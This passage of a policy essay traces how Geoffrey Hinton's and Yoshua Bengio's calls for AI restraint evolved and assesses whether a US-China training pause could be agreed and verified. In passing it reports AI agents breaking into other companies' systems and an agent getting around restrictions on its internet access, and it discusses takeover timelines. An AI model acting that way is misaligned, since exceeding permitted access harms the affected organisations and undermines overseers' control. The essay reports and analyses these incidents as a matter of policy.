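In June 2025 Hinton said on Steven Bartlett's podcast that people would not stop AI, because it is too good for too many things. Four months later he signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, though his signature alone does not show whether he expected any government to comply. Bengio also signed, and commented that new AI systems should be "fundamentally incapable of harming people", according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*.

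His public requests became more urgent after the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In August he told CNN that he did not think the current American government could handle AI and that he expected it to make a mess (Sama News, *مؤسس أبحاث الذكاء الاصطناعي*, in Arabic). In September he supported Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. He told ABC Radio in Australia that Amodei's warning was sensible and that it would be foolish to build machines smarter than people before anyone knows how to control them (Wood, 2026, *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*). On 16 September he spoke at a briefing for senators led by Bernie Sanders. WBUR's *The 'godfather' of AI on where the technology is headed* (2026) also described him as joining the call to slow down.

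Three weeks later, in an interview with the podcaster Nayeema Raza on 6 October, Hinton was as sure as ever that AI would not stop. He said that some companies would be willing to slow down and others would not, and that the same was true of countries. He again compared regulation to a steering wheel. He gave Amodei's plan an A and Amodei's courage in proposing it an A+, according to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview. The senators' briefing had made him slightly more optimistic about politics, but he pointed out that the senators who came were already worried about AI.

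A week after that, The Guardian published an interview in which he used the example of a bus to explain why he gives numbers at all. In a passage that Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* quotes, he said people would not get on a bus if they heard it had a 10 per cent chance of crashing. With AI, he added, there would be no second chance. The bus comparison seems to support stopping AI development, whereas the steering wheel comparison assumes that development continues. He could reply that everybody is already on the bus, but then the natural request would be for the driver to brake, which is roughly what he had asked for in September.

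He also said that "winning a race to superintelligence is a lot like winning a global nuclear war" because nobody wins (NDTV, *Trump Doesn't Understand AI, Says Godfather Of AI*). If governments agreed with him, they would be in an assurance game, in which each would prefer to pause as long as the others did, and verification would be the main remaining obstacle to a joint pause.

In November he told The Guardian that an accident on the scale of Chernobyl might come that year or the next. He was thinking of a cyberattack that caused widespread power failures or stopped the payment system for a week. He said it would bring the world's leaders, except Trump, to their senses. 444's Hungarian report *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026) also records this remark. He backed a plan for compulsory testing of the most capable models, independent evaluation and common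 standards between governments. According to a Chinese translation of the interview on Sina, the president of Finland and 32 other countries supported the plan. Hinton thought that people were still in control and could probably avoid disaster if they made an enormous effort, and that they might well make it.

Later that month he told PBS's *Firing Line* that readers of his new book should demand regulation, and called it absurd to let AI companies regulate themselves. The Chinese news site Guancha published a translation under a quoted headline to the effect that China understands AI far better than the American government does.

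### The two records

The tables list what each man said about the danger, the chances of agreement and what people should do. They exclude journalists' estimates of his beliefs. A dash means only that there is no remark of his own for that cell.

**Hinton**

| Date | Severity, or expected date of superintelligence | Feasibility | Remedy asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| March to May 2023 | Chance of extinction between 1 and 100 per cent; smarter machines perhaps in five years | A pause is "utterly unrealistic"; rivals could agree on preventing a takeover | Equal resources for capability and control |
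| February 2024 | — | Slowing down is "not feasible" | Research into benevolent AI; no open release of the largest models |
| December 2024 | 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction within thirty years | — | Urgent research on stopping AI from wanting control |
| April 2025 | 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI takes control | — | A third of computing power for safety |
| June 2025 | — | People will not stop AI | — |
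| September 2025 | Superintelligence in five to twenty years | Many Chinese officials understand the danger | Maternal AI |
| October 2025 | — | — | Prohibition of superintelligence until scientists and the public agree |
| December 2025 | Superintelligence sooner than he had expected | Countries will cooperate against a takeover, but not America under Trump | Maternal AI; national institutes that share safety methods |
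| August and September 2026 | Chance of losing control well above 1 and well below 99 per cent | The American government cannot handle AI | A slowdown; no superintelligence before control is solved |
| October 2026 | Perhaps one or two years left to prepare | AI will not stop; some companies and countries would slow down and others would not | Approval before release; Amodei's plan |
| November 2026 | Superintelligence in the next few years | An accident could alert every leader but Trump | Approval before release; compulsory testing to common standards |

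**Bengio**

| Date | Severity, or expected date of superintelligence | Feasibility | Remedy asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 will not become autonomous; long-term risks need weighing by their probability | The hope is "slim" | A six-month pause, then more ambitious measures |
| August to December 2023 | — | Regulation is "unlikely to shield us perfectly" | Talks with China; approval before full training; defensive AI |
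| July 2024 | — | A treaty needs a common interest and verification | Treaties; controls on chips; joint safety research |
| June 2025 | — | — | AI without goals of its own |
| October 2025 | — | — | Prohibition of superintelligence; AI that is safe by design |
| April 2026 | Even a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe is unacceptable | Many specialists think verification quite feasible, but too few people work on it | AI guardrails; proof of safety from every developer |
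| September 2026 | Humanity is losing control of AI | — | International institutions and treaties |

Hinton strengthened his requests twice, supporting a prohibition in October 2025 and, in September 2026, a slowdown of the kind he had called infeasible in February 2024. He did not give a higher estimate of the danger on either occasion. He put it at 10 to 20 per cent in both December 2024 and April 2025, and the range he gave ABC Radio is almost as wide as the one he gave CBS in 2023. He told ABC Radio that such estimates rest on instinct, so even a large change in them would be hard to interpret.

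### Whether he became more hopeful about agreement

If Hinton's proposals depended only on his view of feasibility, both changes should have come after better news about coordination. There was some good news. His opinion of Chinese officials had improved before he signed the 2025 statement, and in 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said they wanted a slower pace. Their statements are directly relevant to his 2023 remarks about competition between companies.

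But he became much more pessimistic about the American government over the same period, and any prohibition or lasting slowdown would need its support. He was no less wary of companies, telling Raza that they usually say they favour sensible regulation but dislike it once it becomes actual rules. He also doesn't seem to have said that secret training had become easier to detect, although verification was his best objection to a joint pause.

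He called for a slowdown about two months before his most hopeful recorded remark, that people might well make the necessary effort. Even then, he thought it might take a disaster to make governments take the risk seriously, which suggests he didn't expect them to agree soon. Greater hope of agreement is therefore a weak explanation for either change.

### Whether he expected superintelligence sooner

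The evidence that he changed his estimate of when superintelligence will arrive is much stronger. He told *Firing Line* that he used to think it was 10 or 20 years away, but that people inside the big technology companies now fear it could arrive in the next few years. He also said it is not yet too late to prevent a takeover, but that it might be in a few years.

If superintelligence is closer, a slowdown can be much more useful without being any easier to achieve. Suppose researchers need eight years to find out how to make AI care about people. If superintelligence is 15 years away, they have enough time and a slowdown adds little. If it is four years away, they will finish four years too late unless developers work at half the speed. So in 2026 Hinton could want a slowdown to leave time for making AI benevolent, and still think, as he had in Toronto, that this was the main task.

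He did think there was very little time. The one or two years he mentioned to Raza were the time left to prepare, not the time until a catastrophe. In late September he and Bengio had co-authored a paper with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and others on what might follow if AI took over much of AI research. They described how AI that helps to build better AI could speed up its own development, but acknowledged that the evidence was preliminary and that shortages of computing power or data might slow the process. On 11 November Hinton called it "terrifying" that Paul Christiano thought a takeover could happen within 18 months (La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026).

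This explanation fits October 2025 less well. In the spring of 2023, Hinton thought that machines more intelligent than people might be five years away. In September 2025, a month before he signed the statement, the early end of his range was still five years, so his earliest date had moved from 2028 to 2030. In an interview published that December, he told Zhao that the money and talent going into AI would bring superintelligence even sooner than he had expected. He may have been changing his mind around the time he signed, but the record does not show a change before then.

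### Whether the request had changed

Hinton may have found the 2025 statement easier to sign than the 2023 letter, since it was not, in Stuart Russell's view, a moratorium in the usual sense. Both the statement and a slowdown would still allow the AI family doctor that Hinton had described to PBS. Judging by his interview with Raza, he still opposed stopping AI altogether. He told her that young people who refuse to use AI because of its risks are making a mistake.

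The statement was also vaguer than the letter. Anyone could see within weeks whether the laboratories were observing a six-month pause, but the signatories in 2025 did not say who would enforce a ban or by when. A person could therefore sign the statement believing that a ban ought to happen without predicting that it would.

This is probably the best explanation of his October 2025 signature, because it requires no change in his opinions. But it does not explain why he signed despite his doubts about verification. Those doubts count against the prohibition too, since a company could develop superintelligence in secret at least as easily as it could break a pause.

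By September 2026 he had changed his mind, not just his wording, about whether to call for a slowdown. In February 2024 he had rejected slowing down as well as stopping, on the grounds that there was too much money in going fast. In September 2026, when there was far more money in it, he said that developers needed to slow down.

His other remarks are less consistent with this pattern. In another CNN interview, quoted by Tom's Guide, he seemed to support a pause, saying it would be "foolish to keep developing these things" until people understood how to live with them. He had said something very similar to the New York Times in May 2023, the same week he called a pause unrealistic. He seems to have believed all along that nobody would agree to a halt, even when he thought one would be wise.

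### Whether company heads made it respectable

Amodei published his proposal on 12 September 2026, and within two days Hinton was supporting it on Australian radio. Company heads may have made it respectable to ask for a slowdown. A scientist who called for one in 2024 risked looking naive, but by September 2026 Hinton was agreeing with the head of a leading AI company. If so, he could ask for a slowdown with less risk to his reputation, even if he thought the request no more likely to succeed.

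The timing fits this explanation very well, though partly because interviewers asked Hinton about Amodei's essay that week. But it doesn't explain the 2025 statement, which Hinton signed eleven months before Amodei made his proposal. Fear of embarrassment is also unlikely to have kept him quiet about a slowdown. He told the makers of a documentary released in 2026 that he needed to stake his whole reputation on these warnings, and he calls Trump a "corrupt, senile felon" in newspapers.

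That remark about his reputation also raises the possibility that he backed a remedy that was still unlikely because he thought his support could now change more. His Nobel Prize in 2024 had given him more influence, and by 2026 senators were listening to him. He may have thought the same about Amodei's plan, because a well-known scientist can do more for a proposal that a company head has already made than for one that no company will consider.

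Company heads can affect a proposal's feasibility as well as its respectability, and nobody can cleanly separate the two effects. Amodei's offer to act first gave Hinton some evidence that at least one rival would accept restraint. Hinton said he admired the courage of the offer, which suggests he thought it was sincere. So the companies may have made feasibility part of the reason for his change in September 2026, even though his view of the American government made coordination seem less feasible. The nearer date and Amodei's proposal together explain that change better than either does alone.

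### The comparison with Bengio

Bengio's requests for restraint changed much less. He asked for a pause in 2023, for treaties in every year from 2023 to 2026 except perhaps 2025, and for a prohibition in 2025. He was never very hopeful about any of them.

Bengio's work changed most on the technical side. In 2025, when Hinton was moving towards a prohibition, Bengio was setting up LawZero. This counts against the claim that events pushed every worried scientist towards bolder political demands, although Bengio had less room to move in that direction because he had started with the bolder demand. He also fitted his technical work, unlike his political requests, to what companies might accept.

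Bengio and Hinton now hold similar positions. They signed the same statement in 2025 and the same paper in 2026, and both want developers to prove that their systems are safe. They still differ in how they treat remedies they think are unlikely to be adopted. Bengio calls for them while saying that the odds are poor. Hinton used to dismiss a pause, and he still tends to present what he wants as something other than a halt.

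Two scientists are too few to support a general claim about how experts choose their proposals. Bengio declined in 2026 to give a figure for the danger, so there is little to compare with Hinton's changing dates. Most of Hinton's record consists of answers to other people's questions, so his silence about verification in 2026 means very little if no interviewer raised it. Several of the late interviews circulate widely in translation, which can easily lose a hedge such as "might well".

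The larger difficulty is that several events that could have changed Hinton's mind happened within about three months in the autumn of 2026. He saw AI agents attack a company, heard from insiders that superintelligence was near, and watched two company heads ask for a slower pace. He may not know himself which of these changed his mind. Only his 2025 signature came before all of them, and he has explained it least. An interviewer could learn a lot by asking him whether he would sign the March 2023 letter today, and if so, what he now believes that he didn't believe then.

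## How infeasible agreement between the United States and China is

Hinton's prediction that China would not stop has never been tested directly, because no American government has offered to stop training advanced AI if China does the same. But one can still assess how close the two countries are to meeting the conditions for a joint halt. Both governments would have to want restraint, believe that the other wanted it too, and have some way to check what the other was doing. The agreement would also have to survive domestic politics, including a change of president in Washington.

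These four conditions are related, because a government that badly wants a halt will let in more inspectors and push harder to get the agreement through its legislature. If each had an even chance, the chance of all four would therefore be higher than the one in sixteen expected if they were unrelated.

### Whether either government wants restraint

Washington and Beijing responded quickly to Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown on 12 September 2026. ANI, an Indian news agency, described his three steps that month: outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Global cooperation would have to include China. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He wanted a crackdown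 on chip smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad.

China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that America wanted "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei asked for restrictions to slow China down while accepting that he would eventually need its cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

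This hostile reply is weak evidence about whether China would agree to a joint pause. Amodei was asking China to accept fewer chips as well as a slower pace, and he runs a company, so he could not offer American restraint in return. Still, a government keen on a slowdown could have welcomed the call for a slower pace and rejected the rest of the essay, and the ministry did not do so in the remarks that Stan quotes.

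Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, gives a better reason to doubt that Beijing wants a halt. In Chan (2026), *China is scared of AI*, he argues that Chinese policymakers mostly worry that chatbots will say the wrong thing about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, make children dependent on them, or help start a mass movement against the Communist Party. Developers must register most new public models and put them through tests before release, but the tests generally target these risks.

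Chan traces the difference partly to computing power. American developers fear that AI that improves AI could soon escape human control. Chinese companies are also working on such AI, but they have fewer chips and progress more slowly, so they think a loss of control is a long way off. If he is right, the American export controls that slow Chinese AI down also give Chinese officials less reason to fear it.

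Beijing's concern is growing, however. Chan reports that Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of "loss of control" in July 2026, and that a senior cybersecurity official later warned of "extreme loss of control" after American models broke into other organisations' systems. The Wire China quotes an author who toured Chinese AI institutes and companies and found that people brought up AI safety unprompted, though his friends in the Biden administration had led him to expect the opposite. Researchers and engineers don't decide whether China pauses, but people like them advise the government.

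In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive and author, calls the belief that China won't slow down if America does "complete BS". He may be right, but Chan's account supports a more modest conclusion, that Chinese leaders don't yet see a crisis that would justify a slowdown and Chinese companies are trying to go faster to close the gap.

The clearest refusal has come from the United States. Trump rejected Amodei's idea in September because he wanted to keep America's lead. On 19 November, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he said he opposed strong regulations to control "SI", his term for AI, and added, "Frankly, I won't allow that," according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

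America may also have more to lose from a pause. China's best models are only a few months behind America's, though it has about a seventh of the computing power by an estimate in *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, an Economist article in the Hindustan Times. The March 2023 letter would have barred only systems more powerful than GPT-4. Chinese companies could use a six-month pause of that kind to catch up, because they could keep training until they reached the limit. Hinton said that China would get a big lead if America stopped alone, but he did not consider that a joint pause might also suit China. A halt to all training would instead preserve America's lead, so Beijing would have much less reason to accept it.

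### Whether each side believes the other

With the scores used earlier and a 10 per cent chance of a takeover, each government would prefer to pause only if it were about 69 per cent sure that the other would too. The two countries' official contacts on AI suggest that both are far less sure than that.

Joe Biden and Xi approved talks on AI risk when they met in California in 2023, and delegations met in Switzerland in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, told the paper that Chinese officials naturally view American proposals to limit a technology "as being a trap". Seth Center, who led the American delegation, says in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks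 on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that the Chinese officials were courteous but sought geopolitical advantage. He was negotiating against them, but he also thinks that more Chinese researchers now take the risks seriously and that China's leaders discuss them more openly.

The governments did reach one understanding in Peru in November 2024, when they agreed that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. This required little of either government, because neither much wanted to let AI launch its missiles, and it did not limit the development of AI. Official talks on AI then lapsed until 2026. As late as May of that year, Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance.

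Four months later, the two governments announced such talks. The White House said they had set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", whose next exchange would take place "by November 2026". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes this alongside the Chinese text, which is almost identical but refers to an "AI Dialogue" with an exchange "in November". So people who had called even talks politically impossible were proved wrong within months, although talks are much easier to agree on than a halt.

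In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, described how the channel could work. Each government would first require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then agree how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and appoint technical staff to send and receive the warnings. Triolo expected a likely trigger to be an AI agent breaking into a website in the other country. But as of 17 November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

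American officials had higher hopes for the November exchange. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the countries to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, and they also had trade, farming and Iran to discuss. Trump said afterwards that they favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition". Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control.

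The most specific result concerned weapons. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. This goes further than the nuclear understanding because it covers conventional weapons, but it again leaves both countries free to train whatever AI systems they like. Bessent did not describe a separate session of the new dialogue in that account, so it is unclear whether officials held the promised exchange.

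Several events in the same months made each side trust the other less. On 8 September, American security agencies accused Chinese laboratories of systematically extracting data from American models to train their own, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China's commerce ministry called this normal industry practice. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips. Thorbecke (2026) noted in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that a social media account tied to China's state broadcaster had already warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country.

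Some American hawks fear that China would agree too readily. NIPP (2026), a defence think tank, argues that Beijing strongly favours arms control for AI because it intends to cheat. NIPP expects that American companies would mostly obey a treaty because courts could enforce it, while the Communist Party would make sure that its own members did not. It compares this to Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and to the Soviet Union in the Cold War. NIPP's prediction that China would promise to stop contradicts Hinton's premise that it would refuse. The legal difference is real, but it is a reason to insist on inspections, and it would rule out a treaty only if inspections could not work.

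The alert channel could slowly build some trust. If Beijing reports an accident that Washington would not have discovered otherwise, it gives evidence of honesty, since the report somewhat hurts its own reputation. But according to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who has negotiated with Russia on nuclear weapons, thinks the results of the September summit may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. He argues that China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up.

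### What inspectors could and could not detect

Hinton's best argument against a joint pause was that nobody could know whether a rival was training AI in secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examined how far that is true, assuming the cheater would be a well-funded government. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, so they have reason to hope a treaty could work, but they openly acknowledge the gaps in verification.

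Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, so inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to detect any removals. They could start at once if governments let them in. However, counting declared chips would miss smuggled ones and would not show what any of the chips were being used for.

A chip could also report its location by answering a signal from a known server. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within ten milliseconds would prove that the chip was within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key. If somebody extracted the key, another device could answer in the chip's place while the chip was somewhere else.

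Finding out what known chips are doing is harder. One method is to account for their time. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a thirty-day month. Its owner lists every job, and inspectors confirm 95 per cent of the chip-hours by rerunning samples of the jobs. That leaves 360,000 chip-hours unconfirmed. If a forbidden training run needs a million, this centre could not have done it alone that month, but three such centres together could have. If researchers find a way to train the same system with half the computing power, two centres would be enough.

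Inspectors would also need a data centre where they could repeat the jobs without stealing trade or military secrets, and none exists that both governments would trust. Measuring electricity use would be less intrusive, but a determined government could probably disguise training as something else. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast links to one another and only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry text answers to users but not the much larger updates that groups must exchange to train a big model together.

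Another proposal is to fit a secure processor beside each chip to check that the chip is doing the declared work. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. Where none of this gives enough assurance, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) provides for the cruder measure of switching the chips off and having inspectors confirm that they stay off.

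| Method | What it could show | What it could miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Declared chips are still in place | Undeclared chips, and what any chip is doing | Ready if inspectors get access |
| Location signals from chips | Roughly where a chip is | Chips whose keys somebody has stolen | Needs more secure chips |
| Accounting for chip time | How the owner used most of the time | Runs spread over many centres | Needs a data centre both sides trust |
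| Slow links between groups of chips | Groups cannot easily train together | Training small enough for one group | Needs minor changes and access |
| Secure processors beside chips | Whether work matches its description | Tampering by a skilled government | Perhaps under two years for one version |
| Switching chips off | No training on those chips | Training anywhere else | Ready if inspectors get access |

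Switching chips off is easy to check but expensive, because the same chips could be running medical software or a bank's customer service. When the technology to verify an agreement is missing, negotiators can often make up for it by agreeing to more access for inspectors or to giving up more uses of the chips. Whether compliance can be checked therefore depends heavily on how much each government wants the agreement.

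Secret data centres remain the weakest point in verification. *The Manhattan Trap* expresses confidence that satellites could spot the enormous data centres a superintelligence project would need. That is plausible while developers have no reason to hide them. But Scher and Thiergart expect that cheats under a treaty would spread training over many small sites, perhaps with 5,000 chips each, so they would rather track chips from the factory than search for buildings.

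Export controls help inspectors because they leave fewer governments with large numbers of chips. But the controls are also one of China's main complaints, and they encourage Chinese companies to make their own chips. Bessent thinks China is many years behind in chipmaking, but if it catches up, it will have a supply of chips that foreign inspectors have never monitored.

Inspections can make a joint pause acceptable to the United States even if they miss some cheating. With the earlier scores, the United States prefers a joint pause if it puts the chance of Chinese cheating below about 31 per cent. Suppose officials begin at 50 per cent, and inspections detect cheating 70 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm. After a clean inspection, the chance that China is cheating falls to (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5), or about 23 per cent, so the officials prefer to pause. Officials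 who begin at 90 per cent would need inspections that detect cheating about 95 per cent of the time. Verification can therefore overcome moderate distrust much more easily than the stronger distrust in the NIPP paper.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that, given strong political will, governments could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to do so very soon. They also say most of the methods need years of research first. Hinton was therefore right that nobody could reliably detect secret training in 2023, but detecting it is partly an engineering problem that people can work on before any government wants a treaty.

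### Whether an agreement would survive at home

Specialists in arms control are also pessimistic. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who founded the AI security firm Gladstone AI, interviewed leading arms-control negotiators and published "Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty". Jeremie Harris gave Shapira two reasons in 2026. The Senate would have to ratify a treaty, which he thinks makes it a non-starter, and the technology to confirm that China had stopped does not yet exist.

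Negotiators know better than computer scientists what the Senate will approve, so their doubts on this point deserve more weight than Hinton's. How much more depends on how many negotiators the brothers asked and how they chose them. Negotiators who spent their careers on missiles may also underestimate how quickly a new danger could change the politics.

A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the US senators present. The Senate approved New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, by 71 votes to 26 in 2010, only six more than it needed. New Paradigms Forum's *Leveraging Strength into Peace* recounts that the Senate approved an earlier treaty, START II, in 1996, but it never came into force. The Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, did not approve it until 2000, and then only on conditions about missile defence that the United States never met. China's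 legislature is very unlikely to defy Xi, so the risk of rejection lies mostly in the US Senate.

A president can avoid the Senate by making a political commitment instead of a treaty, as Biden did in Peru and Trump did in Shenzhen, but his successor can drop it just as easily. Barack Obama never submitted the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to the Senate as a treaty, and Trump withdrew from it three years later. After seeing that, Chinese leaders could reasonably doubt that an American promise to pause would outlast the president who made it.

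The Harrises think a disaster could make agreement between the United States and China feasible. In Jeremie Harris's example, a rogue AI leaves 93 million people without power for a month, two million die, and Trump then negotiates directly with Xi. Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, told The Economist that concrete joint steps might need "some accident or crisis", and Hinton has said something similar.

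A disaster would make leaders want an agreement without giving them a way to verify it. They might want to stop all large training runs within weeks, but the secure processors would take up to two years. The Harrises therefore want America to prepare its enforcement tools now. Leaders might also blame each other. If a Chinese system shut down an American power grid, American leaders could easily mistake an accident for an attack. A working alert channel would matter far more in that situation than it does today.

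### How New START dealt with cheating

New START is a useful precedent because it worked for years and then failed publicly. According to a Lawfare podcast, Obama and the Russian president Dmitry Medvedev signed it in April 2010, and it took effect in February 2011 for ten years and could be extended once for five more. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each country could make up to 18 inspections a year at short notice. The two countries also exchanged lists of their weapons twice a year, notified each other when they moved weapons, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites.

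Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume, and in January 2023 the United States formally accused it of breaking the treaty. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation the next month but said it would keep to the treaty's limits on weapons. The United States responded by withholding some of the data the treaty required and revoking visas for Russian inspectors, measures it could reverse if Russia complied again. It did not build more warheads in response. American officials pressed Russia to return, but Russia refused to discuss this while Washington supported Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association's *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control*.

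The treaty's main limits roughly held for three years after one party stopped obeying the inspection rules. Both countries could still count missile silos and submarines from space, and neither could build hundreds of missiles quickly, so each had time to respond to cheating.

Governments that caught each other cheating on an AI pause would have little time to respond. Satellite images can show a data centre but not what its chips are doing, and a forbidden training run might take only a few months. If China expelled the inspectors, the United States would probably have to decide within weeks whether to resume training. An agreement would need to settle the response in advance, for example by specifying how many days without an inspection would release the other side from its promise.

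The New START nuclear treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) blames Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China's growing arsenal. A crisis over Taiwan could likewise end an AI agreement, even if both countries were complying with it.

China has never accepted limits like these on its own nuclear weapons. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) argues that talks with America and Russia would be neither fair nor realistic while China has far fewer warheads. A country with a seventh of its rival's computing power could object to a halt to all training on the same grounds. But Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks that AI measures connected with nuclear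 weapons may be easier to agree on than most other limits on either technology, and the understandings reached in Peru and Shenzhen support this view.

### Companies that stopped by themselves

Some developers stopped some of their training in 2026. OpenAI wrote in its September post *Path to Astra* that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks that summer, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and had delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. In late September it stopped training its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident that it had better safeguards. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

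These pauses disprove the strongest version of the competition argument, that no leading company will ever pause while its rivals continue. They also show that stopping is technically easy. But each company was dealing with faults in its own systems that could expose it to lawsuits and new regulation, so it had good reason to stop regardless of what its competitors did. In a coordinated halt, a company would have to stop because of a danger all developers create together, and keep its word even when its own models seemed to be behaving well.

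The pauses were also short or covered only part of the company's work. Two weeks is about a twelfth of the six months the 2023 letter asked for. The companies decided when it was safe to start again and announced what they had done, and no rival had the right to inspect them. Their example is therefore weak evidence of whether the United States and China could trust each other to halt.

The suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 after launch was a different kind of restraint, because it affected a finished model rather than the training of a new one. It shows that access to a dangerous model can be cut off after release if the developer has kept the weights private, although the company can still train its next model in the meantime.

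### Which conditions are furthest from being met

The main thing missing for an agreement is the desire for restraint, which is currently weaker in Washington than Hinton's premise suggests. Trump has said he will not allow strong controls. China's government has shown little desire for a slowdown, but nobody has offered it one without chip restrictions attached, so the claim that it would refuse is still a guess.

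The two countries also have little trust in each other. The contacts of 2026 are a real improvement on two years of silence, but they concern accidents and weapons, and neither country has yet had to trust the other to give up anything it wanted. Compliance is easier to check than Hinton thought, at least for declared chips, though secret and widely scattered training could still go undetected. The Senate is very unlikely to approve a treaty for now, and although the presidents could quickly make a promise to each other, either could break it just as quickly.

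Hinton's "utterly unrealistic" is therefore a fair description of a joint pause in the next year or so, but not mainly for the reason he gave. Over a longer period, judging each condition separately can easily make agreement look less likely than it is. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of an AI disaster that frightens both governments, and that each of the four conditions has an 80 per cent chance of being met after a disaster but only a 20 per cent chance without one. Each condition then has a 38 per cent chance overall, and multiplying the four together gives about 2 per cent. But the chance of meeting all four is actually about 12 per cent, because a disaster would make them all more likely at once. Almost all of that chance depends on having a way to check compliance ready by then, which is the one condition that engineers can work on without waiting for either president.

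## Whether advisers should discount remedies that are unlikely to be adopted

Suppose Hinton was right in 2023 that governments and companies would almost certainly refuse to pause. Whether he should still have asked for a pause depends on what asking would have achieved, compared with other uses of his influence.

### An invented example

Every figure in this example is invented. AI carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. An international halt would cut that risk by 10 percentage points, and a research mandate, a law that makes companies spend more on safety research, by 1.5. A scientist has to decide which to campaign for.

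| | Halt | Research mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in risk if governments adopt it | 10 points | 1.5 points |
| Chance that they adopt it | 2% | 40% |
| Cut multiplied by chance | 0.2 points | 0.6 points |
| Rise in the chance if she campaigns for it | 1 point | 5 points |
| Cut in risk from her campaign | 0.1 points | 0.075 points |

If the adviser only multiplies each remedy's cut in risk by its chance of adoption, the mandate looks three times as good as the halt, which would need a 6 per cent chance of adoption to match it. Somebody who dismisses a remedy as unrealistic is probably doing a rough version of this calculation.

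But the scientist doesn't decide what governments adopt. She can only make the halt or the mandate more likely, and the mandate has a 40 per cent chance even if she says nothing. If she can raise the halt's chance by 1 percentage point or the mandate's by 5, she does more good by supporting the halt. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, supporting the halt would save 2 million more lives on average than supporting the mandate.

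Her choice should therefore depend on how much she can change the odds of adoption, not on feasibility alone. Low feasibility is still some evidence of low influence, because whatever makes a halt unlikely, such as a president who opposes it, usually also makes it hard for one scientist to change the odds. She would also have little influence over a law that Congress is 99 per cent certain to pass, since she could raise its chances by at most 1 percentage point.

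The comparison is very sensitive to guesses about her influence. If her campaign raised the halt's chance by only half a point, it would reduce risk by 0.05 points, and the mandate would be the better choice. Nobody can measure a scientist's influence that finely. Two scientists who agree about both the danger and the odds can therefore reasonably ask for different remedies, which may partly explain why Bengio signed the March 2023 letter and Hinton did not.

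### What severity decides

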